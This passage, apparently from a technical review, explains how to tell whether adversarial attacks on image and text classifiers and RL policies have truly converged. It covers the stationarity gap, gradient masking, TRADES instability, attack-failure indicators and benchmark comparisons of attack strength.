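In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions based on its observations of an environment, and training increases its return, the total reward it collects. An adversary can perturb the observations within a limit to minimise the return. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) extended the convergence theorem to this setting in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. Their bound has the same form, with an error floor of 2L²δ/μ for a δ-approximate adversary. Because this adversary minimises, they assume strong convexity in the perturbation, which is as restrictive as the strong concavity assumed for images.

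They consider only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. Under that condition, the policy with the highest ordinary return is also the most robust, so robustness need not lower return in principle. However, training guarantees only a stationary policy, and which one it reaches depends on the adversary.

Li and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained policies without an adversary, with the strongest adversary they could compute, and with their remedy, BARPO. The table gives the ordinary return and the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

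| Robot | No adversary: ordinary / attacked | Strongest adversary: ordinary / attacked | BARPO: ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary made the policies far more robust but reduced their ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this drop in return to the shape of the objective. The adversary sharply lowers the value of fragile policies but hardly changes that of robust ones, so fragile policies that lie between two robust ones form a valley that gradient training cannot cross to reach the better side. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at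 a poor stationary policy for this reason.

In BARPO, the adversary looks for the perturbation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than the one that minimises the return. This adversary is weaker against robust policies with low returns and gives training a smoother path away from them. The full method also mixes in the ordinary training objective. Even without that objective, training with the new adversary raised the return by 75% to 156% without an attack and by 4% to 209% under attack, compared with training with the strongest adversary.

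The attacked returns rose although the training adversary's objective was no longer to minimise them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more damaging adversary always makes better training data. This doesn't show that a larger gap is better, because BARPO's adversary solves a different inner problem and may solve it quite precisely. A closer parallel to the schedule of Wang and colleagues would keep the return-minimising adversary and gradually tighten its tolerance, to test whether policies still get trapped.

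## What a large gap reveals about an attack

Where the loss is differentiable, a large stationarity gap shows that an attack stopped before reaching even a local maximum, whether or not the loss is concave. Any positive gap means that a short enough move towards the best corner of the cube would raise the loss. If the attack also failed to change the label, that failure is only weak evidence that the image is robust.

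Suppose the label changes once the two-pixel loss from the opening example exceeds 1.3. After two steps, PGD has reached a loss of 1.24, so the attack fails if it stops there, but the gap is 0.24. A third step leads to (8, 5), where the loss is 1.39 and the label has changed. However, the gap doesn't prove that an allowed input can change the label. If the label changed only above 1.5, the gap after two steps would still be 0.24, but no allowed input would succeed because the maximum loss is 1.48.

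### Two TRADES runs with different seeds

The most detailed use of the gap to check an attack concerns TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its loss for one image has two terms:

ℓ(θ, x⁰, y) + β · max over allowed x of Σⱼ pⱼ(x⁰) log(pⱼ(x⁰)/pⱼ(x)).

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities on the clean and the perturbed image, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If a perturbation moves the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. With β = 3, it adds 0.68 to a clean loss of 0.11. The attack inside TRADES maximises this divergence, so it does not use the correct label.

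*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* compares two 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seed. Both used β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
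| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks better in the first two rows, but it is about half as robust under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack is by far the strongest single attack on that network, which points to gradient masking. The experiments chose checkpoints in the usual way, by keeping the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images. This makes the problem worse because masking raises that accuracy.

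The stationarity gap reveals the problem during training. In the unstable run, it jumped within one epoch, while PGD accuracy barely changed. The loss surface around the images was also far more jagged than in the regular run. On such a surface, the slopes are steep and keep changing sign, so PGD pushes pixels back and forth. Many pixels end up away from the limits that would raise the loss, which makes the gap large. Masking like that in Atzmon's model makes the gap small instead, because the gradients vanish.

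### Agreement between gradients

The TRADES experiments also tracked the step-wise gradient cosine similarity, which is the average cosine similarity between the gradient's signs at each pair of attack steps. If no gradient component is zero and a fraction f of the signs differ between two steps, their similarity is 1 − 2f. It is 0.8 when 10% of the signs differ and zero when half do, as expected for random signs. In the unstable run, the average shifted sharply in the same epoch as the gap.

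An appendix to *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* connects the gap and the similarity for an image with a single pixel. If the slope always has the same sign, the pixel moves to the matching limit, where the gap is zero. A positive gap should therefore mean that the sign changed along the way. The printed proof overlooks the case where the pixel reaches its limit on the last step and the slope there has the opposite sign. The similarity misses this change because it leaves out the gradient at the final point. The proof holds if the attack has at least one more step than the pixel needs to reach its limit. It then extends to any number of pixels, since sign steps move each pixel separately.

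Gradients can disagree even when the gap is small. On the two-pixel loss, the second slope is negative at the clean input and positive at the next three points. Of the six pairs of steps in the four-step attack, three have a similarity of 0 and three have a similarity of 1, so the average is 0.5. The attack still ends at the worst allowed input, with a gap of zero. Disagreement between gradients can mean that PGD has failed to find a consistent direction, or that it has corrected an earlier step.

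Gradient agreement from one step to the next is also a poor measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small Fashion-MNIST networks and analysed, for each network, 3,000 images it had classified correctly before the attack. Two adversarially trained networks had similar gradient agreement and similar average loss curves, although their robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps an attack needed to change the predicted label distinguished them better.

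### How often TRADES fails and how noise repairs it

The TRADES experiments used ten seeds per setting to measure how common the problem is. A run counted as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
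|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The learning rate also affects stability. With β = 3 and batches of 128, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at higher values. Cutting the learning rate late in training, as most people do, did not help at β = 1. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

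The cause seems to be the divergence term. When the gap began to rise, the parameter gradient of that term spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified the attacked training images better than the clean ones, so the attack inside TRADES was helping the network. Replacing that attack with ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy removed the instability but lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

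Some unstable runs recovered without help. In one of them, the gap fell to nearly zero in the same epoch in which clean training accuracy dipped, as if a difficult batch had knocked the network out of a bad region. The proposed remedy imitates this:

1. After each epoch, attack the validation images and compute their average gap.
2. If the gap exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.
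3. Never save a checkpoint whose gap is above the threshold.

The noise worsens the predictions, which leads to larger parameter updates. The table shows average results on CIFAR-100 with β = 3. Weight perturbation, in the last row, trains the network at slightly worsened parameters to flatten the loss surface.

| Runs | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
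| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Unstable seeds, with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |
| Ordinary PGD as the inner attack | 50.26% | 24.22% | 19.98% |
| With weight perturbation | 57.07% | 31.80% | 16.23% |

The remedy brings the unstable seeds back to the level of the regular runs. Part of the gain may come from the checkpoint rule alone, since it discards the epochs with inflated PGD accuracy, and these averages do not separate its effect from that of the noise. The noise appears to have its own effect. In the run shown in detail, the gap rose at epoch 102 and stayed high without noise, but returned to normal after noisy batches in epoch 103. Anyone copying the method has to choose the threshold, because *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* gives no value for it.

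### Indicators of attack failure

An attack can fail for reasons that the gap doesn't detect, such as a programming error. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks:

- Unavailable gradients: the input gradient is exactly zero, or computing it produces an error.
- Unstable predictions: the loss at random points very close to the input differs from the loss at the input by 10% or more on average.
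- Silent success: the attack found an adversarial input but returned a later one that the model classifies correctly.
- Incomplete optimisation: the loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
- Transfer failure: the result fools the substitute model on which the attack ran but not the defended model.
- Unconstrained failure: the attack fails even with no perturbation limit, although an adversarial input must then exist.

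The PGD code in four widely used attack libraries suffered from silent success because it returned the last point instead of the best one. The stationarity gap can also differ greatly between these two points.

The check for incomplete optimisation is the closest to the gap. Let Bₖ be the best loss found up to step k of an n-step attack. The indicator fires if

|Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀| / (max B − min B) ≥ 0.01,

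that is, if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. It measures progress the attack has made, whereas the gap estimates progress it could still make. The two can disagree. Take one pixel with the loss −(r − 0.05)², ε = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. From r = −0.1, PGD moves to 0, then to 0.1, then back to 0, and so on forever. Its best loss stops improving after the first step, so in a long run the indicator stays silent. But the gap never falls below 0.01, because the maximum at r = 0.05 is always half a step away.

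Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each, and then repaired the attacks. The third column gives the share of images on which the original attack was still improving when it stopped.

| Defence | How it works | Still improving | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Trains the network to give extreme scores | None | 95% | 1% |
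| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest activations in a layer | 11% | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Alters each image at random | 90% | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tries to detect adversarial inputs | 74% | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Compresses the image first | None | 74% | 1% |
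| Deep neural rejection | Adds a class for suspicious inputs | 100% | 75% | 3% |

None of the indicators fired on two control networks, one without a defence and one with adversarial training. The ensemble is the simplest case of an attack that stopped too early. Its original test used ten steps of PGD, and raising this to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to zero. The indicator's 100% is less impressive than it looks because the attack had only ten steps in total. The last ten steps therefore contain all the progress, and the check fires on every attack that improves at all.

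Robust accuracy fell just as far for distillation and JPEG compression, the two defences with no sign of incomplete optimisation. Computing gradients from the raw scores repaired the attack on distillation, and approximating the missing gradient repaired the attack on JPEG compression. For k-winners-take-all, some images still triggered the check after the repair, which suggests that even 9% overestimates its robustness. Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation can overestimate robustness even when it triggers no indicator.

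### PWCF and early termination

AutoAttack ends each gradient run after a fixed number of steps, whatever the state of the search. PWCF, the solver in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, stops when its estimates of how far the input is from being stationary and how far it violates the constraints are both below a tolerance, normally 0.01. If a run hits its iteration limit first, PWCF still reports both estimates, so the user can decide whether to continue.

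PWCF stands for "PyGRANSO with constraint folding". A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with an upper and a lower limit, so the valid pixel range alone imposes 6,144 constraints, enough to make a general solver very slow. Folding replaces a group of constraints with a single one, which requires the Euclidean length of a vector of violations to be zero. Each entry in the vector is the amount by which the input violates one of the original constraints, or zero if there is no violation. The folded constraint has kinks, which PyGRANSO can handle.

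To save time, PWCF runs 20 iterations from each of ten random points and continues only from the most promising. It is still about ten times slower than APGD at maximising the loss, which makes it unsuitable for a training loop.

The evidence that AutoAttack stops too early comes from 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. APGD normally takes 100 steps. When the limit was raised to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100, APGD often reached its best loss only after step 100, and the exact step varied from image to image. For some images, even the higher limits seemed too low.

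This evidence is weaker than it appears, because APGD adapts its schedule to the step limit. Croce and Hein designed it to first check for stalled progress after 22% of its steps, and it cannot reduce its step size before then. The first check comes at step 22 with a limit of 100 but at step 110 with a limit of 500, so at step 100 the longer run is still taking its largest steps. So the longer run reaching its best loss late doesn't show how much the standard run missed.

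Robust accuracy is a more direct test. The next table compares APGD and PWCF, each run with both cross-entropy and margin losses. The last column counts an image as robust only if neither solver found an adversarial example for it with either loss.

| Data and limit | Clean | APGD | PWCF | Square Attack | APGD and PWCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 94.61% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 87.9% | 80.77% |
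| CIFAR-10, per pixel, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 71.6% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, Euclidean, 4.7 | 75.04% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 63.1% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, per pixel, 0.016 | 75.04% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 59.9% | 45.12% |

PWCF is slightly stronger than APGD under the Euclidean limits and weaker under the per-pixel ones. Adding it to APGD lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so on these networks PWCF, which has a proper stopping rule, found few adversarial inputs that APGD missed. The comparison leaves out AutoAttack's targeted attack and FAB, which might have found some of those inputs too.

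Reporting constraint violations is more clearly useful for unusual perturbation sets. One such set is defined by a limit on perceptual distance, which compares images by a neural network's internal activations. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested four attacks under such a limit. With the margin loss, 41.6% of the results from the Fast-LPA attack were outside the allowed set. Another of the attacks, PWCF, succeeded on every image without a violation.

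### False alarms

A large gap can also appear when the attack can increase the loss only slightly or not at all. The simplest cause is the valid pixel range, which is accounted for in the version of the formula that uses each pixel's true limits.

Kinks in a ReLU network are harder to deal with. On the earlier loss 1 − |r|, an attack that stops at r = 0.001 with ε = 0.1 has a gap of 0.101, nearly all of it spurious. PGD with a fixed step size would also jump back and forth across the peak, so successive gradients would point in opposite directions and both measures would wrongly suggest a failed attack. One remedy is gradient sampling, which combines slopes from several nearby points and inspired PWCF's stopping rule. The slopes on either side of the peak, +1 and −1, average to zero, which correctly identifies the peak as stationary.

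For an ordinary attack, one can test the gap by moving a fraction γ of the way to the best corner. This should raise the loss by about γ·c(x) if the linear approximation holds that far. In the example, moving a tenth of the way should raise the loss by 0.010, but the loss falls by 0.008. Each value of γ takes one forward pass to check, and trying several shows how much of the predicted rise can be achieved along that line.

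Any fixed threshold is sensitive to the scale of the loss. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a testing framework, uses one anyway, treating an average input-gradient length above 0.1, which it calls FOSC, as a sign of gradient masking. It also measures the gradient in the wrong place. Under a Euclidean limit, the gradient length is the gap at the clean input divided by ε, so it describes an attack that has not yet taken a step. The test flagged two of ten RobustBench models, with robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21%. Less robust networks would be expected to have steep slopes at the clean image whether or not they mask gradients. Atzmon's model would pass the test because its gradients round to zero.

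An attack that has already changed the label often leaves a large gap, and this false alarm is the easiest to overlook. With two classes, the factor 1 − p_y that shrinks the gap of a confident model is 0.01 when the correct class has a probability of 99% and 0.9 once an attack has pushed that down to 10%. Successful attacks therefore tend to have larger gaps than failed ones, even though they don't need to be improved. In the two TRADES runs, the networks got about 45% of the images wrong without any attack and more than 70% wrong under ten-step PGD, so an average over all images mostly describes inputs that the network already misclassified. Averaging only over the images that the network still classified correctly under attack would show whether its robustness on them is real.

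The indicator for incomplete optimisation has the same weakness. After Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack on input transformations and brought accuracy to zero, the indicator still flagged 3% of the images. PWCF avoids the problem by capping the margin loss at 0.01. Once a wrong class leads by that much, the loss is flat and the solver can stop. Capping the cross-entropy worked less well. With a per-pixel limit on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PWCF was 88.71% with the capped cross-entropy and 68.20% with the capped margin.

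### Comparing an attack with the best known result

One can judge an attack without looking at slopes by comparing it with the best result any attack has found. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) did this in *AttackBench* for 102 implementations of gradient attacks, each limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found. They used these perturbations to draw a curve of robust accuracy against ε, which serves as the empirical optimum.

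Each attack has a curve of its own, on or above that one. Let A be the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the best curve, and F the clean accuracy times the ε at which the best curve reaches zero. The attack's optimality is

(F − A)/(F − A*).

If clean accuracy is 90% and the best curve reaches zero at ε = 0.1, F is 0.09. With A* = 0.030 and A = 0.032, the optimality is 0.058/0.060, or about 97%.

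With per-pixel limits on CIFAR-10, the best attack, a targeted version of APGD, scored 97.6%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. The same algorithm could also score very differently in different software. With a limit on the sum of absolute changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the ART library's version scored only 26%. ART's version made five random starts by default and used up its budget before it could try smaller perturbations.

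Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the same index to build combinations of attacks for a given budget. They object that AutoAttack gives users no way to check how close it came to the optimum. By their measure, it comes very close under per-pixel limits, scoring between 98.29% and 99.65% on 13 models they had not used to choose their combinations. Their own combination, with 12,000 passes per image, scored between 99.12% and 99.87% and matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13. AutoAttack did worse under Euclidean limits, with a low of 93.67%.

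Unlike the stationarity gap, the index can detect a better point far from where an attack stopped. But it needs many other attacks for comparison, and a score of 100% means only that none of them found a smaller perturbation. All the solvers that Scionis and colleagues use to define the optimum follow gradients. If a defence makes those gradients misleading for all of them, the supposed optimum overestimates the model's robustness, and a weak attack can score close to 100%.

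## Why a small gap does not prove robustness

A gap near zero means that, to first order, no allowed move from the current input would raise the loss. An attack can reach such a point even on a model that is easy to fool. The model's scores may be so large that the gradient vanishes, the attack may have ended at a poor local maximum, or the input with the highest loss may still get the correct label. These failures need different checks because fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

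### Vanishing gradients

Take a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose the correct class leads by a margin of 0.5, and the most that an allowed perturbation can take off the margin is ε‖w‖₁ = 1. The worst allowed input then has a margin of −0.5, so the classifier is not robust on this image. At the clean input, the correct class has a probability of 62% and the gap is

c = (1 − p_y)·ε‖w‖₁ = 0.38 × 1 = 0.38.

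Multiplying both scores by a positive constant k doesn't change the predictions or the adversarial inputs, because the margin keeps its sign everywhere. But the gap at the clean input becomes k/(1 + e^(0.5k)).

| k | Margin | Gap | Loss at the clean input | Worst allowed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 50 |

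At k = 100, the gap is practically zero, yet the loss could rise by 50. The normalised gap c(x)/(ε‖g‖₁) is 1 in every row, as it always is at a clean input, so it remains a valid warning unless the gradient is too small for the computer to represent.

Rounding reduces the gradient to zero in two stages. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² as exactly 1. The factor 1 − p_y then becomes zero, and the gradient loses the term that pushes the correct class's score down. The wrong class's probability stays nonzero at larger margins, because 32-bit numbers can represent values as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵. Once the margin exceeds roughly 100, that probability also rounds to zero, and the whole gradient is zero. PGD uses only the signs of the slopes, so it still works when they are tiny, but when they are all exactly zero, the attack stays at its starting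 point and the gap is exactly zero.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, produced such scores by design. It divides the scores by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A first network trains at a high temperature, and its probabilities serve as labels for a second network of the same size, which trains at the same temperature. The second network's temperature is then reset to 1 for deployment. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) explains that this makes the network's predictions more confident.

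To fit its labels at temperature T, the second network learns scores about T times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the scores added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

At T = 100, an attack that changes a few pixels to obtain a chosen wrong label succeeded against the defence in only 0.45% of cases. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to how the attack selects pixels. The success rate rose to 96.4%. The modified attack succeeded in 86% of cases on an ordinary network, so they concluded that distillation had not made the network more secure.

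Their companion paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), repeats the tests with attacks that work directly on the scores. These succeeded on every image. The average per-pixel change they needed on MNIST was 0.18 with distillation and 0.16 without, and on CIFAR-10 it was 0.023 and 0.013. The paper also reports that dividing the scores by T did not make FGSM work against the distilled network, a result its authors could not explain. Correcting the scale therefore does not guarantee that a particular attack will work.

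### Removing the effect of scale

Croce and Hein tested Atzmon's model by dividing its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and counting the gradient entries that were exactly zero. With the original scores, almost every entry was zero. Counting zeros adds almost no work to any evaluation and distinguishes a vanished gradient from a genuine maximum at a corner, where the slopes are usually nonzero.

Their permanent remedy was the scale-free loss in AutoAttack, the difference-of-logits ratio:

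−(z_y − highest wrong score)/(highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does not change this ratio. APGD reduced the accuracy of Atzmon's model to 41.16% when it used a version of the ratio that targets one wrong class at a time, compared with nearly 80% when it used the cross-entropy.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept the cross-entropy and rescaled the scores before every step. They chose the multiplier that makes the most important part of the gradient as large as possible, to minimise the effect of rounding errors. For two classes, this brings the margin to about 1.28. In the linear example above, the gap at the clean input is then 0.56, and multiplying the scores by 100 beforehand does not change it.

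With 100 steps of PGD, the rescaling lowered the accuracy of Atzmon's model from 79.12% to 40.12%. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested with per-pixel limits, it lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 points. They attribute these smaller reductions to rounding as well, but most adversarially trained networks have moderate scores, for which rounding errors should be tiny. Another plausible cause is that rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, and a larger multiplier concentrates the attack on the wrong class with the highest score.

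Rescaling also does not fix an attack's other weaknesses. One of the 14 networks kept 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled attack but only 39.76% under AutoAttack.

### Overconfidence by accident

A model can become overconfident without anyone intending it, as happened to the film-review classifier trained with DDi. The stationarity gap defined here does not apply to text, because words are discrete, but extreme scores also mislead attacks on text.

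*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* scaled up the scores of a finished model, which raised its average confidence on clean reviews from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any prediction. It also trained a model with normalised gradients, the step that makes DDi overconfident. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters. "Corrected" means the attacker first fitted a temperature on separate data.

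| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, corrected | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | – | 20.11% | – |
| Same model, larger scores | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| Trained with normalised gradients | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% | 59.10% | 21.11% |

The scaled model is the clearest case because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary one. Its apparent 37-point advantage under TextFooler disappears after the correction.

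Very low confidence has a similar effect. Shrinking the scores until the model gave its preferred class barely more than 50% probability raised accuracy under DeepWordBug to 32.18%. Fitting the temperature in the usual way lowered accuracy only to 31.52%, but choosing the temperature that made the attack strongest lowered it to 21.98%. An evaluator should therefore try several scales in both directions.

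Some of the benefit of a high temperature is real. Training with normalised gradients at a temperature of 200 raised corrected accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug.

### Poor local maxima

Even accurate gradients can lead an attack to a poor local maximum. Suppose again that the label changes once the two-pixel loss from the opening example exceeds 1.3. An attack that ends at the poor corner (−8, −8) has a gap of zero but fails to change the label, although other allowed inputs would change it. Rescaling the loss cannot help, because it does not move any of the maxima.

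Restarting PGD from a new random point can help. With very small steps, PGD ends at the poor corner whenever it starts with r₁ + r₂ below −4, which happens for 28% of random starts. Two independent starts both fail 8% of the time, and five all fail about once in 570 times. Restarts work less well if few starting points lead to an adversarial input. If only one in 1,000 does, 100 restarts find an adversarial input about 10% of the time.

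Logit pairing is the best-documented real case. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar scores to a clean image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under a PGD attack from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed faster variants that need no adversarial examples, including clean logit pairing, which pairs clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores.

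*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the released ImageNet model at ε = 16/255. The evaluation code used 20 PGD steps by default. Raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and with up to 1,000 steps accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack made the model predict the randomly chosen wrong label on 98.6% of the images.

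In this case the original attack had not converged. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss at each step and found that attacks on the defended network generally needed more steps than attacks on an ordinary one. They did not measure the gap, but it would probably have been clearly positive after 20 steps, so a stationarity check should have exposed the problem. The comparison with the published 27.9% is not exact, because Kannan and colleagues replied that they had obtained that figure with other, unreleased models.

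In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also examined the faster variants. They first ran PGD with its default settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally from 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Data | Training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With many restarts |
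|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the default attack even ranks the two methods in the wrong order. Logit squeezing appears more robust than adversarial training under this attack, but the strongest attack leaves it with a quarter of the accuracy.

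Attacks that stopped too early explain much of the first drop on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The default attack on these datasets took ten steps of ε/8 from a random start, which leaves about three in eight pixels short of the ε limit.

The MNIST results are harder to diagnose. The default attack could move each pixel by 102 levels, more than the 76.5 levels available to a black background pixel, so many runs may well have converged. The stronger attack used 200 steps of 50 levels each. Steps that large can escape a local maximum as well as complete an unfinished ascent, and either effect could explain the drop from 70.6% to 39.0%.

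The further drop from 39.0% to 5.0% came from restarts alone, with the number and size of the steps unchanged. The most likely explanation is that many runs ended at poor local maxima. Mosbach and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the loss around MNIST images and found many local maxima. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a high loss. Still, nobody measured the gap at the final points, and an attack with steps of 50 levels may never settle at a maximum.

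A different kind of attack, SPSA, did not solve the problem. It estimates slopes from loss values at random nearby points, which avoids vanishing or misleading gradients to some extent, but it still climbs the loss locally. From a single start, it left the logit-squeezing network on MNIST with 54.1% accuracy.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend trying many combinations of step size and step count, as well as many restarts. Recording the gap for every failed run would make that search more efficient. If the gap is still large, the run probably needs more or smaller steps. If the gap is near zero and the gradient has not vanished, more steps of the same kind will not help, and the computation is better used on new starting points.

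### When the highest loss is not an error

So far, the problem has been that the attack failed to maximise the loss. But the model can classify an input correctly even when the cross-entropy reaches its true maximum there.

A loss below log 2 guarantees the right label, whatever the number of classes. With K classes, a loss above log K means that the correct class has probability below 1/K, so some other class must have a higher probability. Between these two values, the loss does not determine the label. With two classes there is no such interval, but with eleven it runs from 0.69 to 2.40.

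Suppose that an attack on an eleven-class model can reach two inputs:

| Input | Correct class | Wrong classes | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Ten at 0.06 each | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 0.48 | One at 0.52, the rest at 0 | 0.73 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises the cross-entropy selects A, which has the higher loss but is still classified correctly, so the attack fails even though B is an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the probability is split almost equally among all K classes and the correct class is barely ahead. The loss there grows without limit as K grows, while the loss at a near-tie between two classes stays around 0.69.

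A small gap does not prove robustness because the attacker maximises an upper bound on the classification error, not the error itself. Both attacker and defender care about this error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, but gradient methods cannot use it because it is flat almost everywhere. They use the cross-entropy instead, which is a smooth upper bound on the error when logarithms are taken to base 2. Minimising this bound works for the defender because pushing it down forces the error down, but when the attacker maximises it, the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

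An appendix to their paper has a linear example in which everything else works. There are two inputs and three classes, with scores

z₁ = −x₂, z₂ = −x₁ and z₃ = x₁.

The clean input is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8. The cross-entropy reaches its global maximum of 0.97 at r = (0, 0.8), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the model still predicts the correct class. The gradient there points straight out of the ball, so the gap is exactly zero.

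The perturbation (0.57, 0.57), also of length 0.8, gives scores of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The third class has the highest score, so this input is adversarial, but its loss is only 0.92. Moving straight up raises both wrong classes' scores relative to the correct one, which increases the cross-entropy more than raising a single wrong class's score above it. Restarts cannot fix this attack, because it has already maximised the loss exactly.

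Training on the bound instead of the error still allows a guarantee about robustness. If the error never exceeds the bound at any input, then the worst error in the perturbation set never exceeds the worst value of the bound, so the log 2 threshold still holds for the worst-case loss. Robey and colleagues conclude that the substitution voids all robustness guarantees for both attacks and training, which goes too far for training. In practice, however, models with around 50% robust accuracy have losses far above log 2 on many images, and there the bound gives little information about which ones an attacker can fool.

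### Attacking one wrong class at a time

Their remedy is an adversary that maximises the largest score margin. It runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin overall. If the searches find the true maxima, the sign of that margin shows whether an adversarial example exists, as it does for a verifier.

Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". They ran it for 30 steps from a single start on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. The measured accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, and BETA was about five times faster on average.

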